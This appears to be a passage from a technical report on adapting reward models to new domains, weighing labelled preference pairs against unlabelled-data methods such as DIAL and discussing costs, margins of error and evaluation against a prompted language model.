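In the linear example, a few hundred pairs would correct the course model. Suppose the team adds 300 pairs in which both answers are correct but only the shorter one obeys a word limit. The smallest-norm fit to the old and new pairs then has weights (2, 0, 2), which are the true values. The new pairs add the missing weight on compliance and remove the false weight on length. With 300 pairs, random variation in the labels would leave the predicted preference for the compliant answer between about 84% and 91% (the true value is 88%). The labels would cost $30 to $210 at the $0.10 to $0.70 a pair that the Skywork team paid.

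A large network might not learn so neatly. In GENIES, six added pairs were often enough, but the length shortcut survived even when a tenth of the pairs contradicted it. If the team added the 300 new pairs to a course set of 5,000, they would make up less than 6% of the total. The team should therefore keep some of the new pairs out of training to check whether the shortcut is gone, and could give the rest extra weight or make fewer passes over the old data.

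Unlabelled data are sometimes the better choice. In the transfer from English to Korean legal advice, labelled Korean pairs gave an early advantage, but DIAL caught up as it received more unlabelled Korean text. With a fixed total amount of data, about 60% labelled English and 40% unlabelled Korean worked best. For the essays, where the standard of quality changed, labels were far more valuable. A team that mainly needs its reward model to handle another language or a messier style of writing could reasonably start with DIAL, while one whose dataset lacks constraints or refusals needs labelled examples of them.

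Whichever method a team chooses, it needs some labelled pairs from the new domains to find out whether the method worked. With 300 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about five points, which is larger than many of the gains reported for these methods. The simplest first test is to give a language model a written criterion, with no further training, and measure its accuracy on those pairs. If it beats the course-trained reward model, as Qwen3-8B beat the HelpSteer3 model on RM-Bench, the team may do better to use the language model outside statistics and keep its own reward model for the course.
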